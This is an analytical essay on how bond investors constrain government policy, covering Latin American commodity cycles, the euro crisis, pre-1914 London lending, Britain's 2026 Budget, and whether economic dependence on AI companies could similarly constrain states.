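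Campello's explanation starts from the fact that most Latin American countries save little and export mainly commodities such as oil, copper and soya. When commodity prices are high, exports bring in dollars, so the government depends less on foreign lenders. When American interest rates are low, investors look for higher returns elsewhere and overlook policies they dislike. Together, these conditions reduce the premium investors charge and the government's need to respond to it. When commodity prices fall and American rates rise, the government needs more foreign money just as investors become less willing to provide it.

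This also helps explain why markets keep selling off when a left-wing candidate looks likely to win. Campello argues that investors and voters both remain uncertain whether the candidate would carry out the programme, because that depends on economic conditions that neither group controls. Left-wing presidents sometimes do carry out their programmes. If investors always got their way, they would have no reason to sell, and after three decades of broken promises voters would have stopped believing such programmes.

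Lucio Gutiérrez, a left-wing candidate, won Ecuador's presidency in 2002, when money was scarce, and turned to orthodox policies. Rafael Correa, also from the left, won in 2006, during an oil boom, and carried out much of the left-wing programme he had promised. When his campaign alarmed investors, he suggested that they take a Valium. In Brazil, which depended less on commodity exports, Lula's policies stayed moderate, and markets barely reacted to the 2006 election.

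A currency crisis could push a president to the right without any threat from bondholders. Gutiérrez needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which demanded a change of policy in return. A president who inherits an empty treasury may also have to abandon expensive promises because nobody will finance them at any price. Campello's comparison convincingly shows that scarce dollars change what left-wing governments do, but it is harder to tell how much of the change is due to investors' views about policy.

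Memories of past crises can also restrain governments. In the early 2000s Néstor Kirchner, Argentina's left-wing president, kept the budget in surplus even though high commodity prices should have given him room to spend, while Hugo Chávez in Venezuela intervened heavily in the economy to redistribute income. Kaplan contrasts the two presidents in *Globalization and Austerity Politics in Latin America*, and in *Fighting Past Economic Wars* explains the difference using data on the economic advisers of 16 Latin American governments. Presidents of countries with a history of crises are more likely to appoint mainstream economists, who then pursue budget discipline. A researcher who saw only the surplus might credit investors with restraint that came from the memory of a crisis, though investors may have helped to cause that crisis.

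A boom may only postpone the pressure. *Lessons from Populism in Latin America* (Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner, 2026) studies populist leaders of the past 55 years, using an index based mainly on the rhetoric in their speeches. The most recent wave stayed in power longer than earlier ones, which the study attributes to unusually high commodity prices. Public spending under these leaders eventually grew faster than the economy, the trade balance worsened and inflation began to get out of control. These findings are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that populism caused the damage. But the pattern suggests that if a left-wing president ignores investors during a boom, the next president may have to heed them.

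### When prices move and policy doesn't

Much of the change in a poorer country's borrowing costs has causes other than what its government has done or might do. Campello cites an influential study from the 1990s that attributed half of the capital flowing into Latin America to conditions outside the region.

One reason is that investors judge countries in groups. Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2014), in *Categories, Creditworthiness, and Contagion*, found that professional investors use groupings by region, credit rating and level of market development as a shortcut for judging governments. A country's borrowing costs then depend on its own policies, on global conditions and on how the other countries in its group are doing. If a fund treats Peru and Colombia as similar, bad news from Colombia can raise Peru's yields even though nothing has changed in Peru. Grouping countries saves investors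 money for the same reason that using a short list of indicators does in rich democracies, but it also makes a government's borrowing costs depend partly on other governments' decisions.

The media can create such groups. Nones (2024) argues in *Grouping Acronyms as Heuristic Devices in Sovereign Bond Markets* that investors assess a country partly by how well it fits a label such as BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) or PIIGS (Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain). Rich countries can also end up in a group that investors distrust, as the PIIGS did.

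Naqvi examined how global conditions affect investors' judgement over a full cycle of panic and recovery. In early 2013 Naqvi interviewed 41 participants in emerging bond markets in Hong Kong and Singapore, mainly at investment banks that traded with the big funds. To check how opinions had changed over time, Naqvi also analysed more than 170,000 words of financial journalism published since January 2008.

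Money left emerging markets during the financial crisis and poured back in after 2009, although the larger countries had not fundamentally changed their policies. Low interest rates in rich countries and trouble in other risky markets pushed investors towards emerging-market bonds. As the money arrived, investors also became more positive about these countries' economies. They still considered national policy, but the boom influenced how they judged it.

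The investors knew that global conditions were driving prices. Many still bought, because they had to earn a competitive return and cared more about where the market was heading than about their own opinion of a country. Even funds restricted to emerging markets could leave by selling bonds and holding cash.

Naqvi concludes that governments' efforts to attract foreign money by adopting the policies investors prefer may be futile. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the study covers only one cycle. Global conditions can explain most of the rise and fall in lending even if national policy determines which countries pay more at any given time. Campello's finding that spreads differ between moderate and radical left-wing governments even in booms suggests that national policy does have this effect. But a government that adopts a painful reform to lower its yield takes a real risk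 that a change in American interest rates will wipe out the gain.

In September 2007, investors offered to buy more than four times the $750 million of bonds that Ghana was selling. Mosley (2008), in *Regulatory Choices for Low-Income Countries in a World of Increasing Financial Integration*, similarly warned African governments that such money could leave quickly even if they followed prudent policies, and advised them to open their markets gradually while they improved financial regulation.

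Economists disagree about how much good policy protects a country. Campello attributes Latin America's relatively good performance after 2008 to high commodity prices and low interest rates, and doubts that better policies explain it. Rapetti, in *Economic Crises in Latin America*, emphasises fiscal policy and sound economic management in explaining why the region avoided major crises in the early 2000s despite large capital inflows. The two explanations are hard to separate because a commodity boom also makes it easier to balance a budget.

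This kind of pressure doesn't fit easily into the division between narrow and broad constraints, because a poorer country can face a broad constraint in some years and hardly any in others, with little warning of the change. Investors may tolerate almost anything short of a radical programme during a boom, but in a panic they may sell the bonds of a government whose policies they approved of a month earlier.

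### Foreign bondholders in rich countries

Rich democracies also differ in how much pressure they face. The share of advanced economies' government debt held by foreigners rose from 8% in 1979 to 45% in 2009. Foreign investors can usually leave more easily than domestic ones, because governments can press their own banks and pension funds to keep lending. During Finland's depression in the early 1990s, for example, nearly 40% of domestic investment went into government bonds, which helped save the state from insolvency.

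Rommerskirchen (2019), in *Foreign bond investors and market discipline*, used data on 12 rich countries from 1981 to 2008 to test whether foreign ownership of government bonds changes what investors charge and how governments respond. Because spreads and budgets affect each other, Rommerskirchen estimated the two relationships together.

The share of debt held by foreigners made no detectable difference to how much spreads rose with debt. It did affect governments. In simplified form, the second relationship is

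deficit-cutting measures = spread × (0.076 + 0.005 × foreign share) + other influences,

where the measures are a percentage of GDP, the spread is in percentage points and the foreign share is a percentage. If the spread is one point higher, a government with 20% of its debt in foreign hands adopts additional tax rises or spending cuts worth about 0.18% of GDP. With a foreign share of 60%, the figure is about 0.38%. The average in the data was 0.36% of GDP a year, so the second response would roughly double the usual effort. Below a foreign share of about 10%, spreads had no reliable effect on what governments did.

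Ministers may fear that foreign investors will sell their bonds if the government doesn't act, even though foreign ownership had not made bond prices more sensitive to debt. They may also be more reluctant to pay interest to foreign lenders than to domestic ones, because foreign lenders don't vote or pay much local tax.

The result is suggestive, but the estimate of how the foreign share changes governments' response would not pass the usual 5% significance test. The same model implies that deficit-cutting measures worth 1% of GDP raise spreads by about 0.65 points, when a finance minister would hope to lower them. The measures may have slowed growth enough to worry investors, or the method may not have fully separated cause from effect. The study measures only deficit-cutting, so it is evidence of how strongly governments respond to investors, but not of how many policies investors care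 about.

### How the euro brought default risk back

Euro membership changed which risks investors worry about. Members can't create the currency they borrow in or let their own currency fall to help exporters, but investors no longer have to fear that a single government will inflate its debts away.

*Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, a 2022 conference draft by Barta, Baccaro and Johnston, examined how this exchange worked out in 23 mostly rich countries between 1980 and 2017. They estimated the effects of inflation, debt and social spending on yields in a series of overlapping periods, and compared countries inside the euro with countries whose currencies floated or were fixed to another currency.

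Until the late 2000s, higher inflation raised yields in countries with floating currencies but not in the euro area. Government debt and entitlement spending, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, made little difference to yields in either group until the mid-2000s. Afterwards, euro members with higher debt or entitlement spending paid higher yields, and this penalty lasted. Countries with floating currencies faced similar penalties at the start of the crisis, but these had faded by the mid-2010s.

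The early results support Mosley's account of a narrow constraint in rich democracies, and the later ones show how it can widen. Once investors thought default was possible, they seem to have started demanding higher yields for entitlement spending, which is one part of the budget rather than an economy-wide total like debt. Some of this effect may have come through credit ratings. The lasting penalty may also largely reflect a few troubled countries, since the crisis years affect every estimate for a period that includes them.

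Barta and colleagues found no penalty for inflation anywhere after 2010, but their data end before the post-pandemic surge in prices, so this does not show that investors have stopped caring about inflation. Investors appear to shift their attention to whichever risk seems most likely to cost them money.

Campello found that socialist parties in Greece, Portugal and Spain changed their policies during the euro area crisis much as left-wing presidents in Latin America had done when dollars ran short.

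### Lending before 1914

Investors already worried about default in the decades before the First World War, when capital moved freely and London lent to governments around the world. For this period, Mosley read what lenders wrote to one another, which avoids the risk that people tidy up their account of their work for a researcher. She used the archives of three London merchant banks, including N M Rothschild, which handled over a quarter of the foreign securities sold to the public in London between 1865 and 1914.

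The London Rothschilds wrote to their Paris cousins almost daily. They discussed the risk of lending to Russia in 1906, Japan's public finances, and whether a Brazilian plan to support the price of coffee would work. The coffee plan was a policy for a single industry, the kind of detail that the fund managers Mosley studied ignored in rich democracies. Bankers also met the borrowers' representatives, and Mosley found that the bankers tried hard to secure repayment where they thought the risk of default was high.

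Merchant banks had more reason to study each borrower than a modern fund with money in 20 countries, because they sold the bonds to the public and a default damaged their reputation. Indarte (2022), in *Bad News Bankers*, measured this effect with data on individual bonds from 1869 to 1914. When one government defaulted, the prices of other governments' bonds moved with the defaulting bond six times as much if the same bank had sold both. Investors then also judged countries by category, but they grouped them by the bank that sold their bonds.

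Mosley found that competition between banks reduced the pressure they put on borrowers, as did political and security interests. Few governments then had much of a welfare state, so we can't tell from this period how bankers would have reacted to one.

### What widens the constraint

High debt alone doesn't lead markets to constrain a broader set of policies. Japan can have very high debt and low yields partly because it owes yen, which its central bank can create, and borrows mostly from its own residents. Greece owed euros, and foreigners held about three quarters of its government bonds in late 2008.

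Investors look at more policies when they think a government might not repay its debt. How much this constrains the government depends on how soon it has to borrow, how easily its lenders can withdraw their money and whether credit is scarce worldwide. In Ecuador, Correa could dismiss investors' worries because oil was bringing in dollars, but Lula didn't have that protection when he took office in Brazil.

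Governments can prepare for bad years to some extent. Latin American countries responded to the crises of the 1990s by building up record reserves of foreign currency, which they can use when investors leave. Selling longer-term bonds also helps, though it usually costs more. Borrowing more at home gives governments steadier lenders, but it also leaves the country's banks holding more government bonds, so a default could make those banks fail too.

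## How a limit on borrowing reaches other policies

A government that has to borrow less must raise a tax or cut a programme, even if its investors never asked about either. A limit on the deficit might therefore limit every other policy in practice. If so, it would hardly matter that investors in rich democracies watch only a few figures.

### Mosley's firewall

Mosley answered this objection by comparing macroeconomic indicators with measures of microeconomic policy. She found no correlation above 0.46, on a scale where 0 means that two figures have no straight-line relation and 1 or −1 means that each predicts the other exactly. She concluded that a "firewall" separates the two kinds of policy, so that investors can press for low deficits and low inflation without deciding how governments tax, spend and regulate.

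Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one figure that the other accounts for. The most closely related pair has a correlation of 0.46, which squares to about 0.21, so nearly four fifths of the variation is unexplained even there. If you know that a country's deficit is 3% of GDP, you still know little about its pensions or company tax. This is good evidence against the extreme version of the objection, that low deficits are compatible with only one kind of state.

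However, the arithmetic of a budget produces low correlations anyway. Suppose a deficit is the sum of five items that vary independently and by the same amount. The correlation between each item and the deficit is then

1 ÷ √(number of items) = 1 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.45.

That is just below Mosley's maximum, yet the five items together determine the deficit completely. To reduce the deficit, a minister would have to change at least one of them. So correlations this low don't show that programmes are safe when the deficit has to fall.

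Comparing countries also reveals little about what happens within each one. In the invented example below, investors force four governments to reduce their deficits by 2% of GDP, and all four do so by cutting benefits. The figures are percentages of GDP.

| Country | Deficit before | Benefits before | Deficit after | Benefits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
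| C | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Every government has cut its welfare state because of investors, yet the correlation between deficits and benefits is zero both before and after the cuts. To detect the influence of investors, a researcher would have to follow each country over time and see what it cut when its borrowing costs rose.

The firewall argument is more convincing for policies that aren't part of the budget. A law on dismissing workers costs the government little, so a minister who needs to save money gains nothing directly by changing it. Pressure from investors could still affect such a law if ministers thought changing it would raise growth and therefore tax revenue, but that link is much less direct than the one between the deficit and pensions. The objection is mainly a problem for Mosley's claim about taxes and spending.

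### What a rise in yields does to a budget

Suppose a government has debt of 100% of GDP and spends 40% of GDP on everything except interest. If yields rise by one percentage point, it will pay an extra 1% of GDP in interest every year once it has refinanced all its debt at the higher rate. To keep the deficit unchanged without raising taxes, it has to reduce its other spending from 40% of GDP to 39%, a cut of 2.5%.

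Few governments would spread that cut evenly. If this one protects pensions, health care and defence, and they take up 25 of the 40 points, the whole saving has to come from the other 15. Those programmes lose one fifteenth of their money, or about 7%. In general,

cut to unprotected spending = (extra interest − extra taxes − extra borrowing) ÷ unprotected spending,

with everything on the right measured as a percentage of GDP. The table shows how much the result depends on what the government decides.

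| What the government does | Cut to unprotected spending |
|---|---|
| Protects nothing, no tax rise | 2.5% |
| Protects 25 points, no tax rise | 6.7% |
| Protects 30 points, no tax rise | 10% |
| Protects 25 points, raises half the money from taxes | 3.3% |
| Protects 25 points, raises all the money from taxes | None |

The cut also builds up slowly. If the debt falls due evenly over sixteen years, the cut in the second row is only 1.7% after four years.

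Ministers chose the programmes that lose 7%, along with the voters and earlier governments whose promises they were keeping. But investors forced the government to make a choice it would otherwise have avoided, and every option was worse than the budget it had before. Investors may demand higher interest rates in response to only a few indicators, even when the consequences reach many public services.

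The same pressure therefore restricts some governments much more than others. A party can keep every programme if its voters will accept higher taxes, but it has little else to cut if it has promised both not to raise the main taxes and to protect the largest programmes. In that case, the limit on borrowing affects so many policies in large part because of the party's own promises.

### When governments borrow more instead

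The example assumed that the deficit stays fixed, but governments often let it grow. Economists study this by asking whether governments with more debt run tighter budgets. In simple form, they estimate

budget balance before interest = a + ρ × debt + effect of the business cycle + other influences.

If ρ is 0.05, for example, a government whose debt is higher by 20% of GDP has a budget balance better by 1% of GDP. The BIS found that budget balances improved as debt rose in the 1980s and 1990s, but that this effect had vanished by 2024. It also found that over the past 40 years governments have tended to support the economy in slumps without tightening their budgets as much in good times.

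The BIS suggests reasons for the weaker response to debt. Interest rates stayed below growth rates for years, which made debt look affordable. Voters and politicians may also have grown tired of spending cuts and tax rises, and polarised parties find it harder to agree on them. If low interest rates are the main reason, investors may not have lost any influence, because they were hardly charging governments for extra debt. If fatigue and polarisation matter more, governments may be choosing to pay a premium because cutting the deficit would do them more political harm. The BIS result doesn't show which explanation matters more. It also measures how governments respond to debt, while a direct test of investors' influence would measure how governments respond to yields.

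Either way, the result weakens the claim that a limit on deficits limits all policies, because many governments have not acted as if they faced a fixed limit. The government in the example could borrow the extra 1% of GDP each year and leave its programmes alone. After ten years its debt would be about 10% of GDP higher, ignoring growth. This would eventually add about 0.8% of GDP a year to its interest bill, assuming an interest rate of 5% and the American estimate of how much debt raises yields, and so increase its original shortfall from 1% of GDP to about 1.8%.

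Borrowing more makes sense when the need for it is likely to be temporary, as in a recession or a pandemic, or when voters value a programme enough to justify the interest. It is riskier when the government has to refinance soon, or when investors might take it as a sign of more borrowing to come.

Some governments avoid the dilemma by tightening their budgets when their economies are strong, as the BIS says Chile, Denmark and Sweden, among others, have done. The BIS associates this behaviour more with strong institutions and low initial debt than with just having a fiscal rule, but adds that the quality and enforcement of rules matter.

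### Policies that never reach the market

Researchers can measure how investors react to a policy only if a government proposes it. Ministers may never propose a policy that they expect investors to penalize heavily, which creates a selection problem.

Suppose ministers are considering ten policies. Five would each raise the government's bond yield by 0.01 percentage points, and the other five would each raise it by 0.5 points, so the average increase is about 0.26 points. If ministers foresee these reactions and drop four of the policies with the larger effect, a researcher can study only the remaining six, and finds an average of about 0.09 points. If ministers drop all five, the average is 0.01 points, and investors appear not to care what the government does, even though their expected reaction is what deterred the ministers.

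Much of the evidence for a narrow constraint would miss any policies that governments dropped because they expected investors to object. Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels studied 47 labour and tax reforms that governments had been willing to pass. Left-wing cabinets paid only 0.2 points more to borrow than right-wing ones, but they may already have dropped the plans that investors would have disliked most. Weak market reactions may therefore understate how far investors constrain policy.

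It doesn't follow that a large hidden penalty exists, because ministers can misjudge investors. If a minister drops a policy for fear of a 0.5-point penalty when the actual penalty would have been 0.01 points, fear of the markets has still constrained the government. Ministers can also blame the markets for dropping a policy they never much wanted.

Governments also soften their plans for reasons that have little to do with bonds, as Britain's did with the Employment Rights Act 2025. The OBR expects the final reforms to harm the economy, but probably by substantially less than the 2024 proposals would have. A study of bond yields around the final reforms would miss any reaction to the earlier, stronger proposals. But employers had a far more direct interest in the changes than bondholders did, so the difference between the two versions is not a measure of bond market pressure.

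One way around this problem is to study surprises, which show how investors react when politicians have not acted to prevent a penalty. When Argentina's 2019 primary produced an unexpected result, investors reacted before the winner could reassure them. In 2022 the British government announced tax cuts without softening them first, and bond prices fell sharply. Such cases are unusual, and investors may already distrust a government that ignores the risk, so their reaction could exaggerate the penalty other governments would face.

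Selection bias is a smaller problem in studying deficits than in studying radical programmes. Rich democracies have run deficits of many sizes, so researchers have plenty of cases to compare. Few of these countries have attempted large nationalisations since capital controls ended, so the lack of a measured penalty is very weak evidence about what investors would charge for one.

### Britain's borrowing costs in 2026

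Britain in 2026 shows several of these mechanisms at once. When Andy Burnham took office in July, he appointed John Healey as chancellor, or finance minister. That month, Lyon wrote in *The bond market's guide to appeasing the bond market* (2026) that "the bond market now decides the fate of a government". Yields were high throughout Healey's first months, and he presented his first Budget on 28 October.

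Britain's ten-year yield ranged from about 4.5% to 5.5% between the start of a new conflict in the Middle East, around the beginning of March, and 20 October. It was near the top of that range in mid-September, when the OBR took the interest rates for its budget forecast. It was still high after the Budget, when Investment Week's *M&G Investments’ Andrew Chorlton* (2026) put it at 5.3%. The OBR puts the average since 1935 at around 6%, so these levels are not extreme by historical standards.

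Most of the rise had little to do with the new government. Ten-year yields rose in all the G7 countries, seven large rich economies, and Britain's increase of about 1.25 percentage points was within the range of the others. Yields after inflation rose by about 0.75 points, and the remaining half a point or so compensated investors for higher expected inflation and the risk of it. The OBR concluded that the changes in British yields largely reflected developments common to rich countries. The increase could still include a small premium for Burnham's government, but a large one would probably have pushed Britain outside the range.

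The level of British yields is a separate matter from the recent rise. Britain's interest rates have been among the highest in the G7 since 2022, when a Conservative government was in office. The OBR gives three likely reasons:

- British inflation averaged 9.1% in 2022, compared with 6.4% in the rest of the G7, and has stayed among the highest since.
- Net public debt rose by 19% of GDP between 2019 and 2025, compared with an average of 5% elsewhere in the group.
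- Pension funds and the Bank of England now hold fewer British government bonds, so the government has to attract other buyers who are more sensitive to price.

Inflation and debt are the kind of economy-wide figures that the fund managers in Mosley's study said they watched. The change in who buys the bonds can raise yields even if no investor has changed their opinion of British policy.

The sell-off was mostly global, but it still raised the British government's interest bill and left less money for other things. In early September, the Resolution Foundation's *Who's afraid of the big band bond vigilantes?* (2026) observed that Burnham's promised help with living standards was becoming harder to deliver as British bonds reacted to the conflict. Those plans would have come under pressure even if investors had no objection to them or to Britain's deficit.

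### What investors asked Healey for

The new government had accepted limits on its budget before Healey presented it. It promised to "stick well within" the fiscal rules of the previous chancellor, Rachel Reeves, according to Travers Smith's *Budget Tracker (2026)*. It also kept Labour's promise not to raise income tax, National Insurance or VAT (a sales tax) (Lyon, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). These commitments may be an example of the selection problem, since a government that refused them might have paid more to borrow. But the government may equally have made them to appeal to voters. Nobody can observe the budget Burnham would have chosen if investors had not mattered.

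In September, Healey was reportedly considering a smaller margin against the fiscal rules so that he would not have to raise taxes as much. David Zahn of the fund company Franklin Templeton said this "would not be received well", as Lyon (2026) reported in *Healey plan to slash headroom would 'not be received well' by nervous markets*. He thought investors would wonder whether the change was a one-off or the start of further loosening.

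The table sorts this and other requests that investors made in public, including two from earlier sections.

| Subject | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Beck-Friis, PIMCO (2026) | A deficit of about 3% of GDP |
| Rules | Zahn, Franklin Templeton (2026) | No reduction in the margin against the fiscal rules |
| Composition | Beck-Friis, PIMCO (2026) | No particular mix of taxes and spending, as borrowing matters more |
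| Welfare | Aberdeen Investments (2025) | Action on growing welfare spending |

These requests mostly fit the narrow view. Only Aberdeen's concerns a particular area of spending, and it dates from before the previous year's budget and may really have been about future deficits. But three fund companies are a tiny sample, and Zahn was commenting on a story about the margin, so we can't tell from his answer what he thinks of labour law or taxes on banks.

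Some concerns don't fit any of these groups. Thomas (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*, pointed to the financing choices of the Debt Management Office, the agency that sells the government's bonds. Those choices can affect yields without any change to taxes or programmes. Before the Budget, according to Andrew Chorlton of the fund company M&G, most of the conversation in the bond market was about whether it could be a "do no harm" event. Investors wanted no bad surprises, but the phrase doesn't specify which surprises they would have considered bad.

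The demand for a larger margin is a good example of how a narrow demand affects other policies. The margin, which is the expected surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029-30, fell from £22 billion at the 2025 budget to £15 billion after Healey's. To restore it, Healey would have had to find another £7 billion in tax rises or spending cuts in 2029-30.

That money would have made the government only slightly more likely to meet the rule. The OBR put the chance at 59% with the old margin and 56% with the new one. Even a margin of £50 billion would raise it only to 70%, because forecasts for three years ahead are so unreliable. Investors may have good reason to treat the margin as a signal of how seriously a chancellor takes the rules, much as they use the 3% deficit figure. But a government that rebuilds the margin to reassure them gives up programmes or raises taxes largely to send that signal.

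### What the October Budget changed

Healey's Budget added to borrowing at first and reduced it later. The table shows the direct effect of the government's decisions since March.

| Year | Change in borrowing (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2026-27 | +7.6 |
| 2027-28 | +3.5 |
| 2028-29 | +0.4 |
| 2029-30 | −4.1 |
| 2030-31 | −5.0 |
| 2031-32 | −11.7 |

The early borrowing pays for measures such as a £100 council tax rebate for many English households, a temporary end to VAT on household electricity, another freeze in fuel duty and more defence spending. The later reductions in borrowing come from stricter tax collection, higher taxes on companies, savings and rental income, and lower planned spending by government departments. Banks will also pay a 6% surcharge on their profits, up from 3%, for fifteen months from January 2027.

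These decisions raised the margin for 2029-30 by about £2 billion, from about £13 billion, which made up only a small part of what had been lost since the previous budget. Despite Zahn's warning, Healey let the margin shrink by about a third, and the bond market reacted calmly. Norman (2026) reported no backlash in *Healey avoids bond market backlash with ‘placeholder Budget’*, and Chorlton's article appeared under a headline that the Budget had given the bond market what it wanted.

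The calm reaction doesn't show that investors accept a smaller margin, or higher taxes on banks and landlords, because almost any theory would have predicted it. The extra borrowing in 2026-27 is about 0.24% of GDP, which would raise yields by only 0.04 percentage points on the recent American estimate of 0.16 points for each 1% of GDP. Most of any reaction should also have been in prices before the Budget, because the government had already announced much of the early loosening, investors had known for a month that the margin might shrink, and analysts had named banks as a likely target for higher taxes.

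Norman called it a "placeholder Budget" because it delayed big decisions. The government plans to set departments' budgets in a spending review in 2027 and has brought forward recommendations on the design of a National Care Service to the same year. The Health Foundation, cited by the OBR, estimated that social care reform would cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year. In October, investors had no final plan for departments' budgets or social care to react to.

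The forecast also shows a real choice between protected and unprotected spending. The OBR calculates that, given the government's commitments on the NHS, defence and schools, day-to-day spending would have to be £11 billion higher in 2031-32 to stop the unprotected services from shrinking in real terms after 2028-29. If interest rates rose by another percentage point, annual borrowing would be about £16 billion higher in the medium term, slightly more than the whole margin. This increase is about 0.4% of GDP, compared with 1% in the invented example, partly because Britain would not yet have refinanced all its debt.

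Britain differs from the example, though, in that its government is relying more on taxes than on spending cuts. Borrowing is due to fall by 2.4% of GDP between 2026-27 and 2031-32, and about 60% of that comes from higher revenue. The promise not to raise the main taxes limits revenue less than it seems to, because the government has frozen the thresholds at which people start to pay income tax and its higher rates. As wages rise, people pay tax on a larger share of their income. The OBR expects taxes to pass their historical high of 37.2% of GDP in 2027-28 and to keep rising.

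High borrowing costs have squeezed some British services and raised taxes, but governments have still chosen a larger state. Public spending is forecast to be 44.7% of GDP in 2031-32, 5.5 percentage points more than before the pandemic. Higher debt interest accounts for about 2.5 points of that increase, and other spending for about 3 points.

The government has also changed the state pension, one of the largest welfare programmes. Under the "triple lock", the pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%, so a year of high inflation can permanently raise it relative to earnings. From April 2030, a revised formula will let the pension fall back towards its earlier level relative to earnings. The OBR had projected that debt would reach 300% of GDP by 2075 under the old formula, compared with 260% if pensions followed earnings.

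Aberdeen might welcome this as the action on welfare it had asked for. But there is no evidence that investors brought it about, and it does not reduce the deficits of this year and next, which Beck-Friis says matter most to investors. The government also said it intended to expand social care alongside the reform, which could use up some or all of the saving.

It is also uncertain whether Britain will carry out the planned reduction in borrowing. The OBR notes that governments have repeatedly delayed such plans since 2022 because of new shocks, weak growth and their own decisions. Borrowing is now due to fall to about 2% of GDP in 2029-30, two years later than the OBR forecast in November 2022. The BIS found roughly the same pattern across many countries, where governments fail to tighten budgets in response to rising debt. The OBR calculates that if the budget balance before interest were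 no better in 2030-31 than in 2025-26, debt would start rising unsustainably in the 2030s, about a decade earlier than under the government's March plans.

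## Whether dependence on AI systems would constrain governments narrowly or broadly

Bond investors can press a government because it needs to borrow from them. Governments may also come to need AI systems, and the companies that own them, for tax revenue, economic growth and the daily work of the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a state that depended on AI in this way would pay less attention to its citizens. The paper mainly addresses how much influence citizens would lose and leaves open which policies the dependence would affect. Nobody seems to have measured that, so for now we can only infer it from how bond markets work and from a few early cases.

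### When a government needs its citizens less

Citizens influence a state by voting, and also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI that replaces human work to weaken this second kind of influence, even if elections continue as before.

The invented budget below shows how the government's incentives would change. Total revenue is 100, and the sources not shown supply the other 30.

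| Source of revenue | Revenue today | Lost if the source shrinks by 5% | Revenue once AI does much of the work | Lost if the source shrinks by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 |

Today, a policy that cuts wages by 5% costs this government six times as much revenue as one that drives away 5% of the AI business. Later, the wage cut costs less than half as much as the loss of AI business. This is Block's structural dependence, with AI companies replacing private investors in general. Voters can still remove the government in both cases, so the table covers only one of the pressures the government faces.

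Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the units of text AI models process, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to. It also states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little say in government. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore suggests that a government with another source of income can ignore its citizens, but not that it will.

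*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to the paper, accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens. But it expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, as long as AI systems do what their owners want. If a few people held most of the leverage, the constraint on governments could extend to any policy they had opinions on. A fund manager whose clients want returns has little reason to care about school curricula or abortion law, but a founder who controls an AI company is free to act on views about both.

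The same notes argue that people could respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happened. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Jedlička expects organised opposition and conflict to change the course of events. The American midterm elections of November 2026 are some evidence for this, because voters overwhelmingly backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centre construction.

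Governments still need workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI has had only small effects on American jobs and productivity, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* does treat spending on AI as an early sign of economic dependence, but acknowledges that this spending doesn't show workers have become irrelevant.

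### Investment and tax revenue from the AI industry

Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). The economy depends on this spending less than one might expect from the total. Furman put the part above the earlier trend, 1.3% of GDP, into the Federal Reserve's main economic model, assuming that companies import three quarters of it. On that basis, the buildout has raised GDP by only 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

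If governments collect about a quarter of any extra output in tax, the boom brings in roughly 0.15% of GDP a year, plus whatever they collect on share gains. A government with debt of 100% of GDP would eventually pay the same amount in extra interest if its bonds carried a premium of 0.15 percentage points. That premium is slightly smaller than Mosley's estimate for a left-wing cabinet, but the AI revenue could disappear much faster than a premium builds up. In Furman's simulation, ending both the buildout and the share gains cuts growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which is well short of a recession. A county with several large data centres and few other taxpayers could be far more dependent.

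AI investors seem to react to specific policies. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, technology shares fell sharply. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed much of the selling to fear that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Bond investors in rich democracies rarely show such concern about planning permission for a single industry.

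The table shows how far some shares had fallen during trading that day.

| Company | Main business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 15% |
| Applied Digital, Cipher Digital, IREN | Data centres | More than 14% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out computing power | 12% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | About 6% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | 3% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | 2.5% |
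| Alphabet, Microsoft | Software, advertising and cloud computing | 2% |

Companies that earn most of their money from the buildout generally fell furthest, as we would expect if investors were pricing in a threat to construction. Dislike of the winning party is a less likely explanation, because shares rallied on the Wednesday, when investors already knew the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, though technology shares were already falling (Oreskovic 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

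That day's losses are still a poor measure of what the policy is worth to investors, who were also worried about financing and the return on AI spending. The shares at the top of the table also tend to fall furthest on any bad day. Oddly, the worst losses came on the second day after the vote. Investors may have needed time to work out what the result meant, or may have reacted to something newer, such as comments by technology executives on the Wednesday.

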